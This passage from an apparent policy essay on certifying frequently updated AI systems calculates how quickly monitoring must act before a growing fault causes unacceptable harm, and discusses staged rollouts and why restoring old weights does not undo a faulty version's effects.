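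Dynamic certification therefore needs a rule for how much earlier evidence still counts after an update. Regulators could widen a system's permissions only on evidence from versions that have passed a comparison with a fixed reference, and restrict them on evidence from the current version alone. Bakirtzis and colleagues recognise that regulators would need clear thresholds for both decisions.

### Monitoring has to be faster than the harm

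Continuous monitoring gives regulators more recent evidence, but it prevents harm only if someone can act on it in time. Suppose a fault makes a growing share of a system's answers dangerous. Monitoring can detect it once the share reaches *D*, and the harm becomes unacceptable at *H*. If the share is multiplied by *g* with each five-hour update, the time available for noticing the fault, deciding what to do and restoring an older version is

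5 × ln(*H*/*D*)/ln *g* hours.

With *D* = 2% and *H* = 10%, this gives:

| Growth of the fault per update | Time between detectable and unacceptable harm |
|---|---|
| 1% | 34 days |
| 5% | 6.9 days |
| 10% | 3.5 days |
| 50% | 20 hours |
| 100% | 12 hours |

A monthly review would be just fast enough for the slowest of these faults, if the developer could restore an older version within about three days. A weekly review would be too slow at 5% growth, and even a daily check could come too late at 50%. A more sensitive monitor helps less than one might expect, because the time depends on a logarithm. Halving *D* to 1% adds only about nine hours at 50% growth.

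Some faults give no such warning. If an update makes one answer in 1,000 dangerous and the system gives 10,000 answers an hour, it produces 10 dangerous answers an hour from the moment of release. A monthly review would find the fault after about 15 days on average, by which time the system would have given about 3,650 dangerous answers. If monitoring detected the fault in an hour and restoring the old version took another hour, the total would be 20. In physical systems, even minutes can be too long. The X-15-3 began to break up 17 seconds after its limit cycle started. Such systems need limits that act without waiting for a reviewer.

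Developers often release an update to a small group first, which limits the damage but also provides less evidence. If 1% of users received the faulty version, it would produce one dangerous answer every ten hours on average, so there would be about a 60% chance of seeing none in the five hours before the next update. To benefit from a trial group, the developer has to keep one version in use long enough to learn something about it.

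Restoring old weights also does not undo everything the faulty version did. Code it wrote may already be running in other companies' products, and other agents may have stored its advice in their memories. Its conversations may also be in the next round's training data, so a developer who restores the weights but keeps those data could train the same fault back in.
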